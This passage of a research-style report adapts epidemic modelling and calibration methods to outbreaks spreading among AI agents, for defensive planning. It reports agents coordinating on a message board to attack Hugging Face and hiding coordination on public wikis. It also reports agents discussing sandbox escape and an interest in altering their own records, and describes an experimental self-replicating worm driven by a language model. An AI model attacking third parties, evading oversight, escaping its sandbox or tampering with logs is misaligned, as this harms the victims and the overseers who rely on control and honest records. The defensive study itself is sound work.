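At Slammer's speed, one extra minute of spread multiplies infections by about 130. If infections doubled every five days instead, an extra day would add 15 percent and an extra week would multiply the total by 2.6. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, a fast response for people, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. The blocks relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

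For AI agents, the doubling time depends on R and on the interval between an agent's infection and the infections it causes. If that interval is constant, the doubling time is the interval multiplied by ln 2 / ln R. With an R of 2, the doubling time equals the interval. Agents that infect one another through messages every ten seconds would then spread a failure almost as fast as Slammer, while assistants that infect one another through files opened every five days would match the bottom row of the table. With an R of 1.2, each doubling takes 3.8 intervals. A company may have both kinds of contact, so the modeller should calculate the doubling time for each layer of the network and plan the response around the fastest layer that can sustain an outbreak.

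### Networks with a few very large hubs

Code Red and Slammer could try any address, so the pattern of friendships or emails between users hardly mattered. It matters for a virus that travels by email, and it will often matter for AI agents. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks in which most machines have few links and a few have an enormous number. In their model, infected machines recover and can catch the infection again. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate of infection along one link divided by the rate of recovery. An infection persists only if λ is above this threshold:

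λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here k is the number of links a machine has, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of k². Hubs have a large effect because they are more likely to catch the infection and can pass it to more machines.

Suppose 9,900 AI agents have 5 contacts each and another 100 have 200 each. The average is about 7, so if contacts were even, the threshold would be about 1/7, or 0.14. With the actual uneven contacts, it is 0.016, about a ninth of that. An infection with a λ of 0.05 would therefore persist through the 100 highly connected agents, although a model that used only the average number of contacts would predict that it dies out.

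In an infinitely large network of the kind Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, ⟨k²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero. Any infection can then persist, however weakly it spreads, although it may affect very few machines. In their main example, with an average of six links per machine, a λ of 0.05 keeps about 0.25 percent of machines infected. This fits a puzzling pattern in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared quickly, but the survivors lasted for many months at low levels, even though antivirus software was usually available within weeks. The 1993 paper had instead attributed slow growth to the local exchange of software, and the two explanations are compatible. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that real data had never shown a virus growing exponentially. In July 2001, Code Red grew exponentially by choosing addresses at random instead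 of following existing links.

Real networks are finite, so their threshold does not vanish. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* calculates that the threshold in one type of network with about 10,000 machines is close to a tenth of the threshold in an even network. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that researchers soon recognised a vanishing threshold as unrealistic, but that ignoring uneven contacts can lead to overestimating the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

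A modeller can bound this effect without knowing the whole network, because the threshold can never be lower than one divided by the largest number of contacts any agent has. Agents in the Pilot Protocol network have an average of 6.3 trust links and a maximum of 39, so unevenness could not lower the threshold below about a sixth of its value in an even network. The formula assumes that links are otherwise random, so a simulation on the recorded network is safer when the result is close to the threshold.

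### Where software departs from disease

Someone who adapts an epidemic program to software has to replace several of its assumptions, including those about copying. Viruses mutate, and Covasim gives each person a different viral load. A worm's copies are normally identical, so a simulation can use one transmission probability for each version of the worm. Li and Knickerbocker's *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens* describes some worms that change their appearance with each copy to evade scanners but still perform the same tasks. In a simulation, this should lower the chance of detection and leave the transmission probability unchanged.

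Covasim also varies people's susceptibility by age, but computers with the same flaw and the same software are about equally vulnerable, and those without the flaw are immune. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, infected Windows 2000 machines but only crashed those running Windows NT. Each simulated machine therefore needs a record of its software version instead of a random level of susceptibility. Bose and Shin (2011) add in *Agent-based modeling of malware dynamics in heterogeneous environments* that machines offering similar services often run different versions, so a single figure for the share of vulnerable machines in an organisation can be too crude.

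A worm's author can choose any delay between infection and spread, whereas a disease's incubation period varies within biological limits. Code Red II stayed dormant for 24 hours after infecting a machine. Code Red spread until the 19th of the month, attacked a White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then became inactive. The simulation needs an explicit timetable instead of a randomly drawn delay. A modeller who fitted an ordinary recovery rate to Code Red would conclude that a huge number of machines had recovered at midnight on 19 July, even though they had only stopped spreading the worm.

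Physical distance matters much less for worms than for diseases. On the first day of Code Red's main outbreak, 44 percent of infected machines were in the United States, 11 percent in South Korea and 5 percent in China. The model should replace the geographical map with a map of network addresses, firewalls and access rights, since Code Red II sent seven out of eight probes to addresses similar to the infected machine's own. The model should still include the time of day, because the number of machines spreading Code Red in August rose at around eight in the morning local time and fell as people switched off their computers.

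In most epidemic models, people also recover one by one. A software company can offer a repair to every machine at once, but owners may not install it. Microsoft released its patch 23 days before Code Red's main outbreak. In late July the number of patched machines was still rising by only 1.5 percent a day, but the patched share jumped from 32 to 64 percent after the worm returned. By 14 August it was 66 percent in the United Kingdom and 13 percent in China. The model therefore needs a release date and a delay for each operator instead of a constant recovery rate. The delay may shorten when an outbreak makes the news. It could be nearly the same for all users of an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, but for a model that people have downloaded, it could vary as much as it did for Code Red.

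A machine that recovers from a worm may not be immune to it. Restarting a machine removed Code Red but left the flaw, and many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. Months later, restoring a backup can bring back the flaw if the backup predates the patch, or the worm itself if the backup contains an infected file. The simulation should treat cleaning and patching as separate events, and restoring a backup should return a machine to its state on the day of the backup. The same rule works for an AI agent whose operator restores an old memory file.

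Finally, a worm's designers can respond to what defenders do. A corrected version of Code Red appeared a week after the faulty one. Keeping K fixed while testing a countermeasure ignores such responses, so the modeller should also run a version in which K recovers some time after the countermeasure begins. Attackers may even adapt automatically. OpenAI describes an internal model, GPT-Red, that sends an attack to another model, observes the reply and tries again. OpenAI uses it to train its products to resist attacks, so defenders can adapt automatically too.

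### A worm driven by a language model

AI agents resemble people in some ways and ordinary software in others. The same input usually exploits a conventional software flaw every time, but an AI agent may reject a harmful instruction once and accept it on the next attempt. Transmission is therefore probabilistic, as with disease. Content can also change as it is copied. But as with ordinary software, an operator may be able to reset thousands of agents at once.

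*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment in which computers are the population and an AI agent is the infection. The agent uses a language model to look for weaknesses in each computer, then tries to install a copy of itself. The researchers released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, it took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies had seven generations, and runs reached 5.1 generations on average.

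Code Red needed one particular flaw, but this worm could use many. The machines had different weaknesses, from known software flaws to default passwords. Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the training cutoff of the worm's language model. With access to the published information, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A simulation should therefore list each machine's weaknesses and count the machine as immune only when all of them are fixed. If each machine has three possible weaknesses, and owners have fixed each weakness on 80 percent of machines independently of the others, 49 percent of machines are still open to this kind of worm, compared with 20 percent for a worm that needs one specific flaw.

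Repeated attempts also affect how far a worm spreads. The worm took control in 44 percent of attempts and installed a working copy in 88 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 39 percent per attempt. But different copies kept trying the same machines, so many that resisted at first became infected later. The attempts were not independent, because difficult machines accumulated failures while easy ones dropped out after a few tries. When Guan and colleagues weighted each machine equally, the success rate for taking control rose to between 52 and 55 percent, depending on the type of weakness. Each simulated machine should therefore have its own level of difficulty, because using 39 percent for every attempt would make the hardest machines become infected too soon.

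The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so this figure is not a doubling time. Guan and colleagues attribute the pace to the hundreds of language model requests that each target required. Computing power may also have limited the spread, as bandwidth did for Slammer. All 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors, which allowed about ten simultaneous requests per run no matter how many machines were infected. A real worm might start with less capacity and spread more slowly, or gain capacity as it took over suitable machines. In a separate test, where the worm already had the passwords, it set up its own language model and launched a copy in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

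The 62 percent is not a forecast for a real company, because every machine in the test had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. The worm also did not conceal its activity. But it used a fairly small language model from 2025, and most failed attempts to take control came from errors in its code, which a better model would make less often. The experiment gives a modeller a measured example of the steps in such an outbreak, but the contact network and the share of vulnerable machines have to come from the organisation being simulated.

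Because the worm could rewrite its own program, Guan and colleagues did not trust its logs and checked each machine separately. Investigators of an outbreak among AI agents should likewise avoid relying on logs that an infected agent can alter.

Self-copying instructions can arise without a human designer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that they had arisen during adversarial training, in which a model learns by facing attacks. The instructions had no effect outside simulated tools, so the finding cannot be used to estimate a rate for deployed agents. It is still a reason to start some simulated outbreaks without an attacker and to vary their rate widely.

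## Fitting the simulation to records of real outbreaks

Experiments can measure how often an AI agent accepts harmful content, and logs can show which agents had contact. Other values remain unknown, such as how often failures start spontaneously or what share of infected agents anyone notices. Epidemiologists estimate such values by calibration, adjusting them until the simulated outbreak resembles a recorded one.

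### How modellers calibrate Covasim

Covasim users leave most values fixed, including the length of each disease stage and the risks at each age, whose defaults Kerr and colleagues took mainly from published studies. The main exception is the transmission probability per contact, which users have to fit to their own area. Its default of 0.016 comes from fitting the model to data from Washington and Oregon. Kerr and colleagues say that this is too low for New York City or Lombardy and may be too high for India's first wave.

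The user lets that value vary, and perhaps a few others, such as the number of people infected at the start. The program runs with many combinations of these values and scores each run by how far its cases, deaths and tests are from the recorded numbers. In a simple version, the score is the sum of the gaps, each divided by the recorded number and multiplied by a weight. The combination with the lowest score fits the records best.

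The choice of weights can change which run fits the records better. Suppose an area recorded 1,000 cases, 20 deaths and 10,000 tests. Run A produces 1,100 cases, 30 deaths and 10,000 tests, so its gaps are 10, 50 and 0 percent. Run B produces 1,300 cases, 22 deaths and 10,500 tests, so its gaps are 30, 10 and 5 percent. With equal weights, the gaps add up to 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, so B fits better. If the modeller gives cases five times the weight of the other two, the totals become 1.00 for A and 1.65 for B, so A fits better. A modeller who believes that hospitals recorded deaths more reliably than cases should give deaths more weight, and should choose the weights before seeing how the runs compare.

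Recorded cases are only the infections that somebody found, so the simulation has to include testing, which lets the modeller compare simulated diagnoses with recorded ones. Infections can far outnumber recorded cases. *Estimating the COVID-19 epidemic trajectory and hospital capacity requirements* (Booton, MacGregor and colleagues, 2021) fitted a compartmental model to data from South West England. The region had 7,116 confirmed cases by 11 May 2020, but the model's estimate of the number of people infected by then was about 195,000, or 27 for each confirmed case. A simulation of AI agents likewise needs a detection step, with its own probability and delay.

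### Keeping more than one answer

Reporting only the best fit leaves out other combinations of parameter values that fit almost as well. Booton and colleagues ran their model with 100,000 combinations drawn from plausible ranges, such as 2 to 14 days for the duration of symptoms outside hospital. They scored each run by its likelihood, the probability of the recorded cases and deaths if the run's values were correct, and kept the best 100. In these runs, lockdown pushed R below 1, with a range of 0.5 to 0.7. The number of people infectious on 11 May was much less certain, with a range of 2,003 to 12,051.

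In an individual-level model the likelihood is usually too hard to calculate, because a vast number of different chains of infection could have produced the same records. Approximate Bayesian computation avoids the calculation by using the simulation itself:

1. Choose a plausible range for each unknown value and draw a combination at random.
2. Run the simulation with it.
3. Compare a few summary numbers, such as the total infected and the day of the peak, with the record.
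4. Keep the combination if the difference is below a set tolerance, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until there are enough combinations to show which values are probable.

An invented outbreak at a dinner shows how this works. One infectious guest meets ten susceptible people and infects three. The modeller repeatedly draws a transmission probability anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, simulates the ten contacts, and keeps the value if exactly three people become infected. About one draw in eleven is kept. The kept values average 33 percent, and 95 percent of them lie between 11 and 61 percent, so the probability is still fairly uncertain after one dinner. With thousands of simulated people, an exact match would almost never happen, so the modeller also keeps values whose results fall within a set tolerance of the real count. A looser tolerance saves computing time but admits values that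 fit the outbreak less well.

History matching works by ruling values out. It is useful when each run is slow, because it relies on an emulator, a quick statistical approximation of the simulation. The modeller runs the real simulation for a few hundred well-spaced combinations and trains the emulator on the results. The emulator then predicts the outcome for many untried combinations, along with its own uncertainty. For each one, the modeller calculates

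implausibility = |recorded number − predicted number| / √(E² + D² + M²)

where E is the emulator's uncertainty, D is the error in the data and M allows for the simulation's own simplifications, all as standard deviations. Modellers commonly discard a combination if the result is above 3. They then run the simulation again within the remaining region, train a better emulator and repeat.

Suppose a town recorded 500 influenza cases, D and M are both 40, and the emulator predicts 750 cases for one combination. If E is 100 in the first round, the implausibility is 2.2 and the combination is kept. If more runs reduce E to 20 and the prediction remains 750, the implausibility rises to 4.2 and the combination is ruled out. Unlike approximate Bayesian computation, history matching does not estimate how probable the surviving values are, but it can rule out every combination, which would mean that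 the simulation is wrong or that the data are worse than assumed. With incident reports about AI agents, D would often be so large that the method would rule out very few combinations.

### When different values fit equally well

More computing cannot supply information that is missing from the record. Suppose that, in a simple model without an exposed stage, each infected person in outbreak A infects 0.5 others a day and recovers at a rate of 0.3 a day. In outbreak B, the rates are 0.4 and 0.2. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the difference between the two rates, which is 0.2 a day in both outbreaks. Cases therefore double every three and a half days in both, and a modeller who has only early case counts cannot tell the outbreaks apart.

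| | Outbreak A | Outbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections caused per day | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recovery rate per day | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average infectious period | 3.3 days | 5 days |
| Early growth per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| R after cutting transmission by 45% | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Infected people 30 days after the cut | 53% fewer | 82% more |

The same countermeasure ends outbreak A but only slows outbreak B. A modeller who reported only the best fit might confidently recommend it, even though the choice between the two was effectively arbitrary.

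The missing information is how long people stay infectious. Following about 50 people from infection to recovery would usually be enough to tell an average of 3.3 days from one of 5. Tracing whom each early case infected would also work, as would daily counts of new infections and recoveries, because early in the outbreak their ratio equals R. Even without these data, the curves would eventually separate, since outbreak A would infect about 68 percent of the population and outbreak B about 80 percent, but by then the countermeasure would come too late.

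The infectious period is often easier to determine for AI agents than for people. If infection lasts until a session ends or someone resets it, the operator can take the duration from the logs instead of fitting it. Only the transmission rate then needs fitting, and the outbreak's early growth is enough to estimate it.

A change in reporting can look like a change in transmission. If investigators find a constant 10 percent of cases, the counts are too low but grow at the right rate. If the share they find rises steadily from 10 to 20 percent over ten days, the apparent growth rate is about 0.07 per day too high. For example, an outbreak growing at 0.2 per day would seem to grow at about 0.27 per day.

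People's reactions to an outbreak are particularly hard to estimate. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) tested calibration on 100 artificial epidemics in which people reduced their contacts as deaths rose, so the estimates could be compared with known true values. Even with accurate death counts and the correct model, estimates of how people reacted were biased if the data covered only the first wave. A model that ignored these reactions fitted well at first but was badly wrong after the peak. Small amounts of data on people's behaviour helped a great deal early on, and less later.

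Operators of AI agents also respond to outbreaks by blocking a shared file or pausing a run, so a modeller should record when they do. The check with artificial data is worth copying too. Before fitting the model to real incidents, the modeller can simulate an outbreak with known parameter values, delete whatever the real logs would miss, and see whether the fitting method recovers those values.

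### The message board of July 2026

The richest record of an outbreak-like event among AI agents comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 6,000 of these were files, which agents had split into roughly a million pieces, so counting raw entries would overstate the traffic more than tenfold.

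Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. Two models fit both counts. In the first, there is no contagion, and about 94 agents searching the same software store each find the board independently, at a constant rate. In the second, each participant draws in about 1.7 others an hour at first, and growth follows the logistic curve that fitted the Code Red worm until all of the roughly 76 available agents have joined. These two counts therefore cannot distinguish contagion from independent discovery. The models' predictions differ later, with about 86 participants after nine hours in the first and still 76 in the second.

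Neither model would have predicted 1,200 participants, because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Many agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. A modeller who ignored the batches would overestimate transmission, and one who treated the mass stop as recovery would conclude that agents stop attacking on their own. The simulation should add and remove agents at their actual start and end times.

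The transcripts show what an agent read before it acted, so a modeller can use them to answer questions that the counts leave open. For example, agents took up the harmless habit of using personal mailboxes on the board, and by 13 July over 19,000 messages had used them. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A modeller who had only the dates would probably have taken the second mailbox for a copy of the first. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came some eight hours after the second mailbox, when an agent looked at a third mailbox seven minutes after its creation and then made its own. The unused mailbox is also useful to a modeller, because it is a recorded seed that infected nobody.

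Agents started a board more than once. Agents in the same set of runs had started another board about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about it. OpenAI had wiped a previous board on 6 July, two days before. A simulation that starts with a single seed would therefore miss how readily new boards appeared.

Joining the attack looks more like transmission. On 11 July, after one agent had posted a working method, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The transmission probability per contact would be lower than 90 percent, because each agent could read many messages. If agents typically saw ten independent appeals before joining, the probability per appeal would be about 21 percent, and with a hundred appeals it would be 2.3 percent. Some agents also passed on far more than others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents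 had received work that originated with a single coordinator.

The weakest part of this record is the denominator, the number of agents that could have taken part. About 700 of the board's 1,200 participants, or 58 percent, joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined. For participation in the board itself, the denominator is every agent that could have found it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 participants would be 6 percent of 20,000 or 1.5 percent of 80,000. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to go looking for the board, so the susceptible population may be smaller than either total. The transcripts cannot be used to estimate its size, because OpenAI selected almost all of them by searching for agents that had touched the board.

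OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. To check the final set, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and traced 99 to an agent in it. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board, a direct measure of completeness that few incident records have.

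Two sources of error remain. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. Most transcripts were also too long for people to read, so AI models did much of the classification, including the count of 700 attackers. The results could depend heavily on how strictly the models applied a definition. The share of agents that showed interest in altering their own records was at least 20 percent under a narrow definition and around 50 percent under looser ones.

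### DSEWiki and Moltbook

Anyone can download the DSEWiki data, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on OpenAI's premises. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 edits, and TechSpot counts 14,666 in the published dataset. The wiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and some deleted pages on the sites involved are permanently lost. These gaps are unlikely to be evenly spread over time, because a moderator had already noticed the agents and begun to clean up on 2 June (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

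Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents wrote the posts. The published data contain 3,103 names, while *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an Ars Technica article, reports 3,700. The agents chose these names themselves, so one agent may have used several names, or several agents may have shared one. On the July message board, investigators could use the transcripts to check that a name usually belonged to one agent. The wiki shows only what agents wrote, so investigators can't use it to check this or to identify agents that read a post and ignored it.

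The record includes exact times. On 20 June an agent posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. A modeller needs intervals like this to convert a growth rate into R, but one striking example doesn't establish the average. Slower uses are harder to connect to a post, and unsuccessful ones may have left no trace.

The shape of the curve is also ambiguous. Activity jumped on 16 June, which could mean that a habit had spread or that OpenAI had started a new batch of tasks. It stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues think that OpenAI probably intervened. If so, a simulation that left out the intervention could match the sudden stop only through recovery or a shortage of susceptible agents, and its estimates of both would be wrong.

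For Moltbook, by contrast, the number of posts is known. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted about 2,000 posts containing instructions, or about 0.3 percent of those they searched. The number of agents is less clear, because over 150,000 registered in the first three days but far fewer were active. The 400 accounts that wrote the posts were about 0.3 percent of those early registrations, but would be 2 percent of a population of 20,000. The public posts also do not show who read them, so they cannot be used to count the agents that saw an instruction and did nothing.

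| What calibration needs | July 2026 message board | DSEWiki | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents at risk | Tens of thousands launched, exact number unpublished | Unknown | Known only roughly |
| Who read what | Yes, for most activity | No | No |
| Exposures that did not spread | Only for agents that reached the board | No | No |
| Time of each event | Estimated | Exact for surviving edits | Exact for posts |
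| Known interventions | Yes, though not the cause of the mass stop on 12 July | Inferred from visits to the site | Spam removal by the researchers |

### Reports that arrive late or never

An outbreak has at least two dates, the day it began and the day somebody noticed it. On DSEWiki, an agent first posted successfully on 24 May. The moderator acted nine days later, addresses linked to OpenAI appeared after 28 days, and the public learned of the outbreak on 4 September, after 103 days. A modeller who dated the outbreak by its publication would place it after the Hugging Face attack, although it came first.

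Delays in finding failures also make recent counts too low. Suppose a company's AI agents cause 100 failures every month. The company finds 20 percent of them in the same month, 60 percent by the end of the next, 90 percent by the end of the third and all of them by the end of the fourth. At the end of June, its records show 100 failures for March, 90 for April, 60 for May and 20 for June. Failures appear to be falling, even though the agents still cause 100 a month.

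The usual correction is to divide each month's count by the share of failures that should have come to light by then, which turns June's 20 known failures back into 100. The result is uncertain for recent months, because finding 14 or 26 failures by chance would give 70 or 130. The delays are also easy to underestimate, because most cases in a growing outbreak are recent, and those with long delays are still missing from the records. A modeller should estimate the delays from older cases that have had time to surface.

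Publicity can make this correction inaccurate by changing how hard people look. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, within days of the DSEWiki report, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used. Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites, with activity both before and after the period in the original report. Plotted by date of discovery, these sites would look like an outbreak in September because the search was new, even though the activity was older.

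Comparing two independent searches can show roughly how many incidents both missed. If one team finds 60 incidents, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the teams have found 80 different incidents, so about 20 are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams follow the same clues, as volunteers working from the same published report probably would.

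Incident databases also introduce errors. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has at least two entries for DSEWiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The site labels the summaries as AI-generated, and their dates are two to three years off. A program that read the database would record two outbreaks instead of one, both in the wrong year. These databases are useful for finding incidents, but the dates and counts should come from the investigators.

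### What these records can support

The epidemic models of AI agents described so far were not fitted to any of these outbreaks. Wu and colleagues cite both OpenAI incidents only as motivation, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Russo fitted their unknown rates to incidents.

The July transcripts would allow a limited fit of the simulation. OpenAI, or investigators with the same access, could enter each agent's start and end times, treat the logged reads as contacts, and estimate the chance that reading about the attack led an agent to join it. Agents that read about the attack but did not join would count as exposures that did not spread the behavior. The estimate would apply only to agents already on the board. To estimate how many agents would find such a board, OpenAI would also have to supply a random sample of the tens of thousands it launched, including those that never visited it.

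A modeller can use the public DSEWiki data to discard simulations that produce the wrong number of posts per day, but many combinations of new agents, transmission and intervention would still fit. Reporting one R would therefore be misleading. The modeller can instead compare countermeasures under every combination that fits.

Companies could make the record of the next outbreak much more useful at little cost. Besides each agent's reads and writes, they would need to log when it starts and stops, and when staff first notice a problem and respond. They would also need to keep a random sample of logs from agents that did nothing wrong. Investigators tend to collect the transcripts of agents that misbehaved, but without logs from the others, nobody can calculate how often exposure leads to infection.

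## Testing countermeasures in the simulation

Once a simulation fits the records, the modeller can use it to estimate what a countermeasure would change. In a counterfactual run, the modeller reruns the outbreak with the same population, contacts and fitted values, but adds, removes or delays a single measure.

### Running the same outbreak twice

Two runs with identical settings can, by chance, end with 50 and 500 infected agents, so a useful countermeasure can look harmful if its run is unlucky. An obvious remedy is to use the same random seed for the runs with and without the countermeasure, so that both draw the same random numbers.

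Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain why this is not enough. Most epidemic simulations take all their random numbers from one list, in order. Suppose the first number determines whether Ana's assistant infects Ben's, and the second determines whether Carl's infects Dana's. If the countermeasure disconnects Ana's assistant, the program skips that step and uses the first number for Carl's assistant. Every later step then gets a different number, and the outbreaks simulated with and without the countermeasure soon have little in common.

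Klein and colleagues give each kind of decision its own list of random numbers. Each list has a fixed starting point for each time step, and each individual has a permanent place in every list. When a decision involves two individuals, such as whether one infects the other, the program combines their two numbers. Each individual then gets the same random numbers in the runs with and without the countermeasure, so any difference between the runs comes from the countermeasure.

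Matching the runs this way saves computing because of how variances combine. If X and Y are the total infections with and without the measure, then

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

Suppose each total has a standard deviation of 100. If the runs are unrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of 141, and estimating its average with a standard error of 5 takes 800 pairs of runs. Only 80 pairs are needed if the totals have a correlation of 0.9. In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, matching cut the number of runs more than tenfold when a vaccine reached 5 percent of the population, but only by about 20 percent when it reached 90 percent, because a large effect is easy to detect without matching.

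Another example simulated a circumcision programme that protects men against HIV. Many of the 500 repeats had more infections with the programme than without it when the simulation used ordinary random numbers, but very few did when it used matched numbers. Those few were not errors, because preventing one infection can set off a different chain of events that ends in more infections, so repeats are still necessary even with matched numbers.

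### The Seattle forecast of November 2020

In November 2020, COVID-19 cases were rising quickly in King County, which includes Seattle, and new restrictions such as limits on indoor dining were due to start on 16 November. Kerr and colleagues fitted Covasim to the county's data from 27 January to 14 November and kept eight sets of parameter values. They assumed that the restrictions would cut transmission by 15 percent and that daily tests would stay at the previous week's average. They simulated the rest of the year with the restrictions, without them, and with the restrictions plus 50 percent more testing and five times as much contact tracing.

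The simulation predicted that the restrictions would stop the rise in cases, which Kerr and colleagues call counterintuitive for such modest measures. The result is less surprising if R was only slightly above 1, since a 15 percent cut would bring R below 1 if it started below 1.18.

| Claim | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| With the restrictions, cases would stop rising | Yes, and they did |
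| The number of deaths with the restrictions | Yes. The forecast was too low, but the real number fell within its 80% interval |
| The restrictions would cut transmission by 15% | Not from the case trend alone, because other things could have changed at the same time |
| Without the restrictions, daily infections would have been about three times as high by the end of the year | No |
| More testing and tracing would have roughly halved infections | No |

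The interval for deaths was wide because the county had fewer than ten a day. Kerr and colleagues think the forecast was too low because they assumed infections would stay concentrated among younger adults, as they had been over the summer.

The threefold estimate depends heavily on the assumed 15 percent cut. If each infection takes about six and a half days to cause the next, about seven generations fit between 16 November and the end of December. Without the restrictions, each infection would have caused 1/0.85 times as many new ones, which multiplies infections by 3.1 over seven generations. The same calculation gives about 2 for a 10 percent cut and nearly 5 for a 20 percent cut. The fall in cases does not show which figure is right, because any sufficiently large cut would have produced a fall.

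A company that runs many separate teams of AI agents can check such a claim directly by applying the countermeasure to a random half of the teams and comparing them with the rest. This works only if the teams cannot infect one another.

### Testing, tracing and quarantine

Kerr, Mistry and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling COVID-19 via test-trace-quarantine*, asked how Seattle could return to normal movement without a new wave. Their starting scenario had about 6,000 routine tests a day, compared with 1,800 on 1 June 2020, and tracers reached 70 percent of household and workplace contacts within two days. They then varied six parts of the programme one at a time over 90 simulated days. One was the share of contacts that tracers reached. For the other five, they estimated these effects:

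| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One more diagnosed or quarantined person isolates fully | 1.2 fewer infections |
| One more routine test | 0.2 fewer infections |
| Testing the traced contacts of one case | 0.4 fewer infections |
| A test result arrives one day later | About 4 more infections per person who tests positive |
| Tracing happens one day later | About 2 more infections per traced case |

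Changing one countermeasure at a time can hide how much the countermeasures depend on each other. Without more tracing, even quadrupling the number of tests did not control the epidemic. In a simulated cluster of 100 people, testing found about half of the cases, but isolating them reduced infections only modestly because many had infected others before they were diagnosed.

Tracing also responds to the size of an outbreak, unlike measures that reduce everyone's transmission by a fixed share. In a simulated population of 30,000 with an R0 of 2.5, Kerr and colleagues set distancing, testing and tracing so that each on its own held R at about 1. When they raised R0 to 3.1, neither distancing nor testing at the same level controlled the epidemic, but tracing still held R at about 1 because more cases led to more traced contacts. However, a fairly small spike in cases can overwhelm the tracers.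 A company might search its logs automatically but still need people to review each suspect agent, so its simulation should limit the number of reviews per hour.

Fitted to data up to early June 2020, the model reproduced the diagnoses of the next three months. Kerr and colleagues gave it the actual number of tests for those months, so this checked how the model handles transmission, not whether anyone could have forecast the summer's diagnoses.

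A counterfactual run also has to be long enough for the effects of a change to appear. *Modelling the impact of relaxing COVID‐19 control measures* (Scott, Palmer et al., 2020) simulated the Australian state of Victoria, lifting one restriction at a time and adding five new infections. Opening pubs and bars was the riskiest change because people there meet many strangers whom contact tracers cannot easily find. Small gatherings of people who knew each other were much safer. After cafes or entertainment venues opened, more than two months could pass before infections rose sharply, so a one-month simulation would have made the change look safe. A simulation of AI agents should likewise run for longer than an infected file can sit unread.

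### From health measures to measures for AI agents

The main health measures have rough counterparts for AI agents.

| Health measure | Counterpart | What it changes in the simulation | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | A written warning or a model update | Susceptibility | It can fail in every copy at once |
| Isolation | Disconnecting an agent | The agent's contacts | The agent's files stay in circulation |
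| Contact tracing | Searching logs of who read what | The delay before exposed agents stop work | One company's logs rarely cover another's agents |
| Protecting people with many contacts | Screening widely read files | Transmission through hubs | A new file may infect many readers before anyone knows it is a hub |
| Border control | Limits on outside connections | The number of seeds | Failures can also start inside |

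A vaccination campaign takes months, whereas an operator can add a warning to thousands of agents in minutes. The protection can disappear just as quickly if someone edits the file or switches to another model. It may also be narrow, because the warning that gave near-total protection in earlier experiments told agents to refuse requests that included instructions to pass them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that this covers all the successful content they could generate, since content died out unless it contained clear instructions to spread. They concede that a more sophisticated attack might persuade agents to ignore the warning. A bias hidden in ordinary conversation contains no instruction to spread, so the warning might not cover it.

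By default, isolation in Covasim lowers a person's transmission by 70 percent at home and 90 percent elsewhere. Disconnecting an AI agent can stop its messages completely, but other agents can still open the files it wrote. For the same reason, wiping an agent's memory does not work as long as carrier files remain.

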